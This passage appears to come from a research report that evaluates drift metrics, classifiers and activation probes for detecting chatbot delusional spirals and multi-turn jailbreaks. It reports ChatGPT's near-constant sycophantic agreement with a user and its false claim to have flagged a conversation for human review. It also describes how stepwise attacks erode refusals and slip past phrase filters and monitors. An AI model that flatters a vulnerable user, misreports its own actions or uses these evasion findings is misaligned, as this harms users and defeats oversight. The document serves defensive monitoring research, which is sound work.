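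### One spiral in detail

*Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) describes a real case similar to the invented maths chat. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent 21 days in May 2025 in a delusional spiral with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a form of mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet.

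Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, later analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They contain more than a million words, according to his *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). He applied classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT to study users' emotional well-being. Zeff reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. More than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique, according to Futurism.

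According to Fortune (2025), Adler concluded that OpenAI already had the tools to detect this behaviour as it happened. The rates make that plausible, because a classifier that matches 85% of messages would have had many chances to raise an alarm over three weeks. If the 200 messages were a random sample, the margin of error is only about five percentage points.

The figures don't include how often the same classifiers match ChatGPT's messages to people who come to no harm. GPT-4o was notorious for flattery, so the rate for those users may also have been high. The percentages are also averages over the sample, so they don't show whether agreement rose over time. If it climbed from 40% to 95%, a trend might have stood out well before the end, but if it was 85% from the first day, there was no drift to detect and only the level could have served as a warning. Splitting one user's classifier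 results by day would take little work and would show which pattern that user's conversations followed. Either result would apply to classifiers that judge what each message means, not to word counts.

Near the end, Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review, and later said that several critical flags were in place. It could not flag conversations for review, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler.

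### How risk builds up from turn to turn

The most detailed evidence on how such conversations unfold comes from simulated users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots. They had a language model play people with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each simulated user also had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or becoming dependent on the chatbot. They ran every combination of vulnerability, aim and chatbot three times, which gave 810 conversations of up to ten turns. An LLM judge rated how concerning each of the chatbot's replies was, from 1 to 10.

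The scores rose as conversations went on, and rose fastest with simulated mania and psychosis. A clustering algorithm sorted the conversations into four patterns, and drift metrics would probably suit only one of them:

- In gradual escalation, concern builds up over many turns. This is the case that drift metrics are designed for.
- In early escalation, replies become concerning after the first turn and stay that way. Step distance might jump once, but after that there is little change to measure.
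- In recovery, concern rises and then falls. An alarm at the peak would be too late to prevent the bad replies and might interrupt a conversation that was already improving.
- In low-risk conversations, hardly anything happens, and any alarm is false.

The audit didn't compute any text statistics, so we don't know how well they would separate the patterns. Part of the escalation comes from the design, because the simulated users had instructions to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure, and a conversation stopped once they succeeded. Ten turns is also much shorter than Brooks's three weeks.

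Some signs may appear before a conversation escalates. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested an LLM judge on 30 synthetic dialogues, some of which showed a user forming a one-sided emotional bond with the chatbot. The judge sometimes flagged the bond from the user's first message, which a drift metric can't do because it has no earlier message to compare it with.

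Any test of drift metrics would also depend on uncertain labels. In the audit, 27 clinicians rated 488 exchanges for concerning behaviour. Two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41, slightly below the 0.49 between a clinician and the LLM judge. If experts agree no more than this about a single exchange, they will often disagree about when a conversation became harmful, and so about whether an alarm was early.

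The audit does give a reason to want early alarms. Weilnhammer and colleagues took the first reply to score 7 or more in a conversation, replaced it with a safer version and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower on average than in the unaltered version. That is a small drop on a ten-point scale, but it came from changing one reply and didn't fade noticeably over those turns.

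### Length as a cause of risk

Conversation length itself seems to make chatbots behave worse. The evidence comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the team that had collected the chat logs. The researchers replayed 589 histories of up to about 20 messages, from 18 of the users, to newer models. At each user message, the model received the original conversation so far and wrote one reply, which an LLM judge scored. The researchers then discarded that reply and continued from the original transcript.

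When Moore and colleagues added the 350 messages that had come before a history, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Longer context could have this effect simply because it contains more bad replies for the model to imitate, so they controlled for how often the chatbot had already shown the same kind of behaviour. An extra 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and romantic or personal attachment by about 6.

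The usual remedy for the length confound is to compare harmful conversations with harmless ones of equal length. This is the right way to test whether wording adds information, but it also removes length, a real risk factor that a service could measure directly by counting turns. To be worth adding, a drift metric would have to predict harm better than a turn count on the same conversations.

The replays also show that the rate of delusional behaviour depends heavily on the model. Given the same histories, GPT-4o showed it in 50.3% of tests, GPT-5.4 in 15.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64.1%. The rate in the original replies was 86.2%, but the researchers had picked these passages because the behaviour was present, so the rate would have dropped somewhat even with the same model. A threshold tuned to the replies in the 2025 logs would probably be wrong for a model released a year later. The user's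 messages might be steadier to measure, though users also respond to what the chatbot writes.

Researchers outside the team can't yet use this collection to run the missing test. Moore and colleagues have published the short histories but not the longer versions, because they could not reliably remove identifying details. The short histories' twenty messages amount to about ten turns, enough to compute a type-token ratio but not to follow a spiral over weeks. The test would also need long conversations from unharmed users who discuss the same topics, such as amateur physicists, novelists and people who enjoy talking about whether AI is conscious.

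## Do the statistics warn of stepwise attacks?

In a stepwise attack, each request looks acceptable by itself. Researchers have tested drift metrics more directly on these attacks than on delusional spirals, because they can generate the attacks automatically and check whether each one worked. So far, the signal looks weak. When conversations have the same number of turns, their shape is only somewhat better than chance at predicting whether an attack will succeed. The main study contains no harmless conversations, so it can't show how often the signal would appear in ordinary use.

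### Conversations as paths

That study is *PsychoPass*, which simulated 7,525 attacks. In each, one language model attacked one of four target models, one of which was a copy of the attacker, and a judge model scored how fully each reply met the attacker's goal. An attack succeeded once a reply scored above 0.8 out of 1, and failed if none did within eight turns. Overall, 69.6% succeeded, from 48% against gpt-oss-120b to 81% against Qwen 2.5 7B. When the target refused, the attacker could withdraw its message and try again, up to twice. The transcripts omit the withdrawn exchanges, so they may contain fewer refusals than a real service would record.

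The researchers turned each message into a point and treated the conversation as a path through those points. They did this once with TF-IDF, using up to 4,096 words, and once with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an encoder far larger than those in most drift studies. They measured straight-line distance instead of cosine distance. For vectors of length 1, straight-line distance is √(2 × cosine distance), so a cosine distance of 0.72 becomes 1.2.

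The table shows some of the study's features for the invented maths and recipe chats, calculated from the made-up vectors in the earlier example. N is the number of messages, here the user's six.

| Feature | Formula | Maths chat | Recipe chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length, L | sum of all steps | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Net displacement, D | distance from first message to last | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Directness | D / L | 0.94 | 1.00 |
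| Average step | L / (N − 1) | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Variation in step length | standard deviation of the steps | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Velocity | D / N | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Cumulative cosine distance made the maths chat's gradual movement look small, a weakness that straight-line distance largely avoids. But most of these features are nearly the same for both chats. The exception is variation in step length, which is higher for the harmless chat because the cook changes subject in a single jump.

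*PsychoPass* also includes circularity, which is meant to show whether a path returns to places it has been, and several features that describe the order of events. One is the longest run of messages over which a dimension of the vector never rises. Another records whether unusually high or low values come early or late. The researchers calculated each feature for the whole conversation, the user's messages alone and the chatbot's replies alone. They then trained two simple classifiers on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. One was logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and the other was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

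### The length confound

Both classifiers used the shape of a conversation to predict whether an attack would succeed, and both reached a near-perfect AUROC of 0.991. The researchers traced most of this result to length.

In this experiment, an attack stops as soon as it succeeds, on average after 3.3 turns, while every failed attack runs for all eight. The rule "fewer than eight turns means success" is therefore wrong only for attacks that succeed on the last turn. Leaving the number of turns out of the features made almost no difference, because path length grows with the number of turns. A three-turn conversation has six messages and so five steps, while an eight-turn conversation has 15 steps. If every step is 1.2 long, the path lengths are 6 and 18, whatever the conversations are about.

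Dividing by the number of messages doesn't reliably fix this. Net displacement has an upper limit, so velocity tends to fall as a conversation gets longer. If both conversations end 1.2 away from where they started, the velocity is 0.20 for the short one and 0.075 for the long one. *PsychoPass* lists velocity and average step among the features that picked up the length signal, even though both formulas divide by length.

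A live monitor couldn't use this signal because, after three turns, it can't determine whether the conversation will end there or continue to eight. The stopping rule is also specific to the experiment, since a real attacker who gets an answer on turn 3 may well ask for more.

Even the direction of the confound depends on how researchers built the dataset. The successful attacks in *PsychoPass* are the short conversations, but the harmful conversations in the CoSafe attack collection are the longer ones, and turn count alone gives a perfect score there. A detector that learned from *PsychoPass* that short conversations are dangerous would rank every pair in CoSafe in the wrong order.

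The researchers estimate that length accounts for about 95% of the original result. They assume that the length and shape features are independent and normally distributed, so that AUROC = Φ(d / √2), where d is the gap between the two groups in standard deviations and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. The original AUROC of 0.991 implies a d of 3.35. The best result at equal length, 0.700, implies a d of 0.74, and 0.74² is about 5% of 3.35². This calculation restates the two AUROCs, so it is not independent evidence. The normality assumption also fits poorly, because every failed attack lasted exactly eight turns.

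### What remains at equal length

To remove the confound, the researchers kept only conversations of at least six turns and looked at the first six turns of each. This left 2,926 conversations, of which 21.9% were successful attacks. AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the classifier and the type of vector.

The best combination was logistic regression with TF-IDF. It had a recall of 68% and a precision of 32%, compared with a precision of 22% for random alarms. These figures imply that it also raised an alarm on about 40% of the failed attacks.

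TF-IDF, which uses word counts, did at least as well as the large embedding model. Its AUROC was about 0.03 higher, slightly more than the variation between repeated runs. This is the study's most encouraging result for metrics that need little compute, because it suggests that a service would lose little by leaving out the embedding model.

The most consistent features differed between the two kinds of vector, though. With TF-IDF, they were the longest run without a rise and the timing of unusually low values, while with embeddings it was path length. No group of features mattered reliably in all four combinations of vector and classifier, and circularity didn't matter reliably in any. A high AUROC for a "path" therefore doesn't show that attacks share one recognisable shape.

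*PsychoPass* interprets the long runs as a sign that the target model is gradually conceding. With TF-IDF, a simpler explanation may be that some words are absent from message after message. Each dimension is a word, and a run continues while that word's weight falls or stays the same. In the maths chat, "irrational" appears only in the first message, so its weight drops once and then stays at zero, which gives the longest possible run, five changes. "Break" appears only in the fifth message, and its longest run is three. The feature may therefore measure how quickly vocabulary turns over, which also happens when a cook changes the subject from lasagne to trains.

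Next, the researchers hid the later turns to see how early the signal appeared. They compared logistic regression on TF-IDF paths with Llama Guard 4, a content filter.

| Turns seen | Path features: AUROC | Path features: precision | Llama Guard 4: AUROC | Llama Guard 4: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 32% | 0.57 | 24% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 32% | 0.52 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 32% | 0.49 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 27% | 0.51 | 10% |
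| 2 | 0.61 | 31% | 0.49 | 4% |

The two-turn result is a forecast, made four to six turns before the attacks succeeded. The six-turn result is only partly a forecast, because some attacks succeeded on turn 6, and in those cases the classifier had already seen the harmful reply.

### Why this is not yet a detector

Every conversation in the study is an attack, so the classifiers learned to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. A service needs to distinguish attacks from all other use. The 40% figure is the rate of alarms on failed attacks, and the study provides no false-positive rate for normal traffic.

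That rate could be high. Successful attacks differ from failed ones mainly in that the chatbot eventually provides what the user wants. In a harmless conversation, it normally does so from the start. If the path features respond to a cooperative chatbot, ordinary conversations could look more like successful attacks than like failed ones. Nobody can tell from these data whether they do, but a test on a few thousand harmless chats would settle it.

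Fixing the length also removed most of the successful attacks, which are the ones a service would want to stop. Of about 5,240 successes in the full set, about 640 (12%) remain in the six-turn set. The other 88% succeeded within five turns. The result at equal length therefore describes only attacks that took more than five turns, and the same features might work better or worse on faster ones.

Some of the remaining signal may also come from identifying the target model. The four models had very different success rates, and the classifiers used features of the chatbot's replies. A classifier that could tell gpt-oss-120b's style from Qwen's after two turns would predict outcomes better than chance without using any information about how attacks develop. Testing each target model separately would show how much of the 0.61 remains.

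The comparison makes Llama Guard look worse than it should, because the filter classifies content by whether it breaks a policy, not by whether an attack will succeed. A perfect attack detector would flag every conversation in this dataset, whether or not the attack succeeded, and would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5, about what Llama Guard scored on the shorter extracts. The path classifiers also had an advantage because they were trained on labelled outcomes from the same simulation. With all six turns visible, Llama Guard raised far fewer alarms, but 43% of them were correct, compared with 32% for the path features.

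The researchers acknowledge further limits. They used only one automated attack method, and they relied on one judge model with one threshold to determine which attacks had succeeded. A different cap on the number of turns would also have changed the length confound.

### Sudden and gradual change

Survival analysis includes the quick failures because it compares, at each turn, all the conversations that are still going. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live after treatment. Its central quantity is the hazard, the chance that a conversation fails at turn t given that it has not failed before.

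*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied this method to 36,951 turns from nine models. Each conversation began with one of 700 exam-style questions that the model had answered correctly. The user then challenged the answer up to eight times, and the conversation counted as a failure when the model first gave a wrong answer. The study involved no forbidden content, so it bears on stepwise attacks only by analogy. It concerns models giving way under repeated pressure, which is also part of what happens in a delusional spiral.

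The researchers tracked two drift metrics based on the user's messages. Step distance is the distance between consecutive messages, and cumulative drift is the sum of those distances so far. Abrupt changes were associated with a much higher risk of failure. For GPT-4o, a one-unit increase in step distance multiplied the hazard by about 4.7. Cumulative drift was associated with lower risk, and in a second type of statistical model it lengthened the expected time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, depending on the chatbot. Li and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt to a conversation that changes gradually.

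Survivorship could produce the same pattern even if the models don't adapt. Suppose 100 conversations each contain an abrupt challenge. In half of them the model is sure of its answer and has a 10% chance of giving way, and in the other half it is unsure and has a 60% chance. The average risk is 35%. After the challenge, 45 of the sure conversations and 20 of the unsure ones remain. If a second challenge carries the same risks, the average falls to about 25%, because most of the unsure conversations have already dropped out. The remaining conversations therefore have a lower average risk even though they have accumulated more drift.

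Another problem is that cumulative drift is a running total, so it grows with every turn. If each step is 0.5, a conversation that ends after its third message has a total of 1.0, and one that reaches its eighth has 3.5. The second type of model uses summaries of whole conversations, so a conversation could have a high total simply because it lasted. Li and colleagues regard the agreement between their two types of model as evidence that the protective effect is real, but survivorship or the running total could affect both.

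The link between abrupt change and failure also calls for caution, because the user's challenges came from eight fixed templates, such as "Are you sure?" and a message that proposes a particular wrong answer. The distance between two templates is nearly the same in every conversation, so step distance partly reflects which template followed which. If the message with the wrong answer is both persuasive and unlike the others, step distance will predict failure even if the change itself has no effect. A test that used freely written messages, or compared conversations at points where the user sent the same template, could show whether the change itself matters.

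Li and colleagues also built a monitor that raises an alarm when the estimated chance of failure within the next two turns passes a threshold. They tested it on 140 conversations, 88 of which failed, and compared it with a simple threshold on drift.

| | Failing conversations with an alarm before failure | Safe conversations with an alarm | Average turn of first alarm, failing conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
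| Survival model | 76% | 19% | 3.3 |
| Drift threshold | 62% | 32% | 3.9 |

The survival model's correct alarms came a median of two turns before the wrong answer. Besides drift, the model used the chatbot's identity and the question's subject and difficulty, and it allowed risk to change over time. The researchers don't report results for the same model without drift, so how much drift helped is unknown. The simple threshold is closer to what a service might use by itself, and it flagged almost a third of the safe conversations. The chatbots were under pressure throughout these "safe" conversations too, so neither 19% nor 32% is a false-positive rate for ordinary traffic.

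### Adding up suspicious phrases

Target-vocabulary density instead tracks wording associated with attacks. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) describes a filter of this kind for services that can't afford to run a language model on every message. The filter searches each user message for five kinds of pattern, such as claims of special authority, and scores the message from 0 to 1.

The difficulty is combining the scores. The average is 0.5 whether a conversation has four messages that each score 0.5 or 20, so it can't show that suspicious behaviour is persistent. Corll instead starts with the highest score and adds 0.45 times the share of messages that contain a match, along with bonuses for variety, escalation and near-repetition. The four-message conversation then scores 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, above the threshold of 0.7, while a conversation with one match worth 0.3 in four messages scores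 only 0.41.

This is one of the few tests with a large harmless group of 10,066 conversations, nearly all of them real chats from WildChat. The filter raised an alarm on 121 of these (1.2%) and caught 90.8% of 588 attacks. But Corll assembled most of those attacks from sentences that already fitted the filter's categories. The recall figure therefore tests how well the formula adds up matches, and gives little evidence of how often attackers use the listed wording.

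The filter caught none of the attacks in two other collections, one of gradually escalating attacks and one of social engineering. Their messages use innocuous language that matches no pattern, so every message scores zero and combining the scores cannot reveal the attack. Phrase lists can therefore have a low false-positive rate and still miss the attacks that motivate drift metrics.

### Checks for future studies

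Any study that claims to detect attacks from drift should compare conversations of equal length. Cutting them all to six turns is simple but discards the quick attacks, which matched sampling keeps. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) chose 2,000 WildChat conversations with the same distribution of turn counts as a set of 537 attacks written by people. Studies should also check word counts, since six short refusals and six long explanations have the same number of turns. *PsychoPass* recommends reporting results both with and without equal lengths, so that readers can see how much length affects them.

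A study should also report the AUROC of the turn count alone. This takes one line of code and would have exposed the problems in both *PsychoPass*'s full dataset and CoSafe. The baseline should count only the turns so far, as a live monitor would have to.

The harmless conversations need to be realistic too. Sheta and colleagues tested a detector that examines how a prompt would change a language model's internal parameters and compares this with the pattern for unsafe prompts. It isn't a drift metric, but the experiment shows how much the comparison group matters. With 183 synthetic harmless conversations, mostly two turns long and on topics such as cooking and travel, the AUROC was 0.98. With the length-matched WildChat conversations, it was 0.76. A threshold that had flagged 9% of the synthetic conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. (Some of the WildChat conversations did contain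 text from known attacks, so not all of those alarms were mistaken, but that can't account for a rate of 91%.)

The choice of attacks matters as much. When Sheta and colleagues replaced the human-written attacks with 149 successful ones from the automated method that *PsychoPass* used, the AUROC fell to 0.31, which means the detector usually scored ordinary conversations as more dangerous than the attacks. Reversing the score would not help, because the detector would then rank most of the human-written attacks below ordinary conversations.

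The most demanding controls are harmless conversations that develop as attacks do, such as a student's questions about chemistry that become more specific each time. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) includes long synthetic examples that change topic and grow more complex without any harmful aim. Anchor distance had an AUROC of 0.55 in a similar test by Mishra and colleagues, who paired each synthetic attack with a harmless conversation of the same length and on the same topic.

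## How do drift metrics compare with learned classifiers, and which is easier to evade?

Detectors that respond to a conversation's meaning have been far more accurate than drift metrics on stepwise attacks, and some now need very little compute. No published study appears to have made the same comparison for delusional spirals.

The most direct comparison uses CRA-Bench, Mishra and colleagues' set of synthetic eight-turn conversations, which pairs each attack with a harmless conversation of the same length and topic. The attacks are split equally among three types: breaking a prohibited procedure into innocent questions, wearing down refusals, and collecting facts about a person.

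### Three signals and a weighted sum

Mishra and colleagues calculate three signals after each turn. The first, S₁, is anchor distance, measured from the user's opening intent to a summary of the conversation's current state.

The second, S₂, tracks how much sensitive information the chatbot has revealed. Software finds the people, organisations and places in the replies and records which attributes of each the chatbot has disclosed. An attribute's weight ranges from 0.05 if it is public to 0.35 if it is restricted. The formula is

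S₂ = Σ wₖaₖ² / Σ mₖ,

where wₖ is the total weight of what the chatbot has disclosed about entity k, aₖ is the share of k's possible attributes that this covers, and mₖ is the weight of a complete profile. Suppose a person has six possible attributes with a total weight of 0.95, and the chatbot has revealed three of them with a total weight of 0.30. S₂ is then 0.30 × 0.5² / 0.95, or 0.08. A complete profile scores 1. Squaring the share makes the last few facts count for much more than the first few, as they do when someone is trying to identify a person.

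The third signal, S₃, is the slope of the chatbot's refusals over a window of six turns, with the sign reversed. If the chatbot refuses three times and then complies three times, the slope is −0.26 and S₃ is 0.26. The software recognises refusals from a list of keywords. Mishra and colleagues note that once refusals begin to fall, S₃ can't respond until the window has filled, which takes up most of an eight-turn conversation.

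The simplest detector adds the three signals with fixed weights:

0.35 × S₁/2 + 0.45 × S₂ + 0.20 × (S₃ rescaled to between 0 and 1).

A conversation's score is the highest value it reaches at any turn.

### Drift against classifiers on the same conversations

The table gives each detector's AUROC. For the second column, GPT-4o-mini reworded the templates behind the conversations. The third column adds two more types of attack. The last column uses 750 human-written attacks from CoSafe and 222 ordinary chats from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to share. These attacks and chats all have three user turns. A dash means the paper gives no overall figure.

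| Detector | Templates | Reworded | Five attack types | Human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift signal alone | 0.55 | 0.62 | – | 0.62 |
| Weighted sum of three signals | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| CRA-Net, a small trained network | 0.99 | 0.83 | – | 0.919 |
| GPT-4o-mini as LLM judge | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | – | – | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | – | – | 0.992 | 0.997 |

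The drift signal's score of 0.55 combines opposite results for different types of attack. Drift separated attacks from harmless conversations almost perfectly when the attacker split up a procedure (0.99) or wore down refusals (1.00), but it ranked every pair the wrong way round when the attacker collected facts about a person (0.00). The harmless conversations paired with that third type ask about famous people such as Marie Curie, and may cover more subjects than a conversation that keeps to a private person's details. After the rewording, the three scores were 1.00, 0.94 and 0.31.

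Drift is informative if the designer already knows which kind of attack to expect, but misleading otherwise. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds to catch 90% of attacks, drift alone and a weighted sum of signals that included drift each flagged 67% of the harmless conversations paired with the attacks. Removing drift from the sum raised its score from 0.60 to 0.67. The best weights they found on the version with five attack types included 0 for drift and 0.95 for the refusal trend, and scored 0.78.

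CRA-Net makes much better use of the same three signals. It is a recurrent network, which processes a few numbers from each turn in order and updates an internal state each time. It also takes in the length of the reply, the turn number and the score from an existing turn-level filter. Because that filter is a content classifier, CRA-Net's results are not a pure test of drift. A version restricted to drift features scored 0.73 on the reworded conversations, compared with 0.62 for the highest drift value alone. How drift changes over a conversation evidently contains some information that its peak does not, but this version still flagged 72% of harmless twins at the threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks.

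The judge and the guard models (language models trained to judge safety) score near-perfectly partly because the test is easy. A reader of the full synthetic conversations can evidently tell the attacks from their twins. On the human-written attacks, Llama Guard falls to 0.695 while Qwen3Guard stays at 0.997, a difference that testing only on synthetic attacks would not have shown.

CRA-Net's 0.919 on human-written attacks is impressive for a network trained only on synthetic ones. But the attacks and the ordinary chats come from different collections, so the network may be picking up differences between the collections, such as reply length, as well as differences in intent. The threshold chosen on synthetic data also didn't carry over to the new data, although the ranking did. At that threshold, the network caught only 21% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%.

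(The paper also lists a false-positive rate of 100% for Qwen3Guard on these conversations, at a threshold that catches 90% of attacks. No detector with an AUROC of 0.997 can have that rate, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

The weighted sum's score of 0.06 means it almost always rated ordinary chats as more dangerous than attacks. Mishra and colleagues saw the same reversal in an earlier, smaller test and attributed it to the drift signal, which responds to topic variety. But the drift signal scored 0.62 on its own, which doesn't fit that explanation. The sensitive-information signal is a more likely cause, because ordinary chats can mention many people and places.

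### What reading the history adds

Few safety classifiers can use earlier turns, as *Conf-Guard* (2026) notes. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) measured the effect of earlier turns by running the same detector with and without them.

Their detector uses the same cosine distance as a drift metric but measures it from different anchors. They first trained a sentence encoder on labelled examples so that harmful texts lie close together and far from harmless ones. They then grouped the examples of each kind into clusters and kept the centres as reference points. If d is the distance from a new text to the nearest harmful centre and b the distance to the nearest harmless one, the score is

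e^(−d/T) / (e^(−d/T) + e^(−b/T)),

where T controls how sharply the score reacts. With d = 0.2, b = 0.5 and T = 0.1, the score is 0.95. The arithmetic is no harder than for anchor distance. The difference is that the designer has supplied examples of harm, so the distance has a direction.

When the detector received only the current user message, it flagged 168 of 328 harmless conversations (51%) at some point. When it received all the user's messages so far, it flagged 72 (22%). The share of attacks it missed also fell, from 6.3% to 4.2%. Half of the harmless conversations contained harmful or toxic words but had harmless goals, and context should help in such cases.

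Some of this gain probably comes from the set-up. Qiu and Li chose the threshold on complete prompts, where the false-positive rate was 11%, and a single message from the middle of a conversation looks less like a complete prompt than the accumulated history does. The attacks also use coded wording, so the gain may differ for attacks in plain language. A second classifier, built on the same encoder, flagged every conversation with or without the history, because its threshold didn't suit partial conversations.

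The largest test of a detector designed for whole conversations is in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. An encoder with 278 million parameters first turns each message into a vector. A smaller network then compares the vectors, taking into account the order and speaker of the messages, and can also use individual words. This avoids comparing every word in the conversation with every other word, which takes a lot of computation in long conversations.

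The researchers trained it on 98,626 conversations and tested it on another 14,038, of which 5,856 were attacks. It had a recall of 92.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, used as an LLM judge, had a recall of 78.3% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The judge was not trained on these datasets, some of which count every attempt as an attack while others count only successful ones. A model that has learned each dataset's conventions has an advantage that might disappear on a new service.

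Most of the harmless test conversations come from ordinary chat collections, so the 2.8% false-positive rate is weak evidence of how often the detector wrongly flags the synthetic ones that develop like attacks. The detector also decided after the last user message, so its recall does not measure early warning.

One variant in the study, directly relevant to drift metrics, replaced the second stage with a plain average of the message vectors, which discards their order. AUROC fell only from 0.987 to 0.960, but the loss was more serious at the operating threshold, where recall fell from 92.1% to 75.6% and false positives rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. Part of that loss is unrelated to order, because averaging also dilutes one harmful message among many harmless ones.

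Most of the signal therefore came from the content of the messages, and their order strengthened it. Shuffling comments in research on hostile discussions between people gave the same result.

### Reading the model's activations

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while it processes text. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only these calculations.

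In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word). They estimate that running a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic's system uses such a probe to look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. On a fixed set of about 7,000 attack exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. In a month-long shadow test, the system scored real traffic without acting on it. The probe sent 5.5% of that traffic to a larger classifier, and the two together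 would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since deployed some in Gemini. They put a probe's cost at less than one ten-thousandth of an LLM monitor's. Their tests include synthetic conversations that escalate over several turns, and security discussions that develop in the same way but never turn malicious. The last column of the table covers single prompts that a language model rewrote to disguise their purpose.

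| Detector | Escalating attacks missed | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe that averages over the text | 63% | 8% | 48% |
| The researchers' selected probe | 26% | 11% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 14% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 21% | 13% | 34% |

The selected probe uses the highest score from any ten-token window, so averaging over a long text can't hide a short harmful passage. The researchers tested this on long documents rather than long conversations. When they hid requests in very long prompts full of computer code, the simple probe missed 99% of the requests and the selected probe missed 3%.

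The multi-turn results are weaker. The probe misses a quarter of escalating attacks, far short of the near-perfect scores on CRA-Bench, and the judges' results are also mixed. Every rate in the look-alike column is a multiple of 1/61, so that test set probably contained only 61 conversations. The difference between 11% and 20% would then be 7 false alarms versus 12, which could be chance.

Part of the weakness may come from training. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists probes from Anthropic and OpenAI, both trained on single-turn labels. The activations reflect earlier turns, because the model processes them before it replies, but training on single-turn labels does little to make a probe use that information.

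A high score on a test set doesn't show what a probe has learned either. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that a probe with an AUROC of 0.998 may be detecting some difference between the two sets of examples other than malicious content, as detectors in earlier studies did with length.

### A drift metric inside the model

Probes can also measure drift. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models to play 275 characters, from a reviewer to a ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. They then subtracted the average across all characters from the average for the model's normal behaviour. This gives a direction in activation space, and a reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual assistant persona.

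The researchers then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another language model as the user. During coding and writing help, the models stayed close to their normal persona. They moved furthest from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. All three models showed this pattern, whichever of three other models played the user.

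These are also the kinds of conversation in which delusional spirals often develop, so the result is suggestive. The metric avoids two weaknesses of anchor distance. Its anchor is the model's normal persona instead of the opening message, so it doesn't reset when the user starts a new chat. The axis also has a direction, so a change of topic, such as from lasagne to train times, should barely affect the score.

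This metric is not yet a warning sign, though. The therapy-like conversations were not all harmful, and an alarm based on the metric could go off mainly for people seeking emotional support. Lu and colleagues did find that distance from the normal persona correlated with more harmful replies on the next turn (0.39 to 0.52), but in that test they had told the model to play a character and then asked it a harmful question. Distance alone also didn't distinguish an angel from a demon. Both were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

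The position depended mostly on what the user had just written. An embedding of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model may therefore drift over a conversation largely because the user's messages become more personal or more philosophical. An operator without access to activations could also train a model to estimate much of the variation in position from the text.

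### Does "cheap" still favour text statistics?

Counting words takes less computation than any other method described here, but embedding-based drift metrics are less clearly efficient. Mishra and colleagues measure drift with the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has about 22 million parameters, around half of which only store word vectors. By the rule that Cunningham and colleagues use, the other half needs roughly 20 million operations per token, more than 50 times as many as their probe. For a company that runs its own model, measuring anchor distance could therefore take more computation than running a trained probe.

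The CRA-Bench timings also show that a simple formula doesn't guarantee a fast monitor. On an ordinary computer, calculating the three signals took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation, while Llama Guard 3-1B took 84 milliseconds to read the whole conversation. At 128 turns, the signals took 1,743 milliseconds per turn because the software reprocesses the conversation so far at each turn. Better code would prevent that growth.

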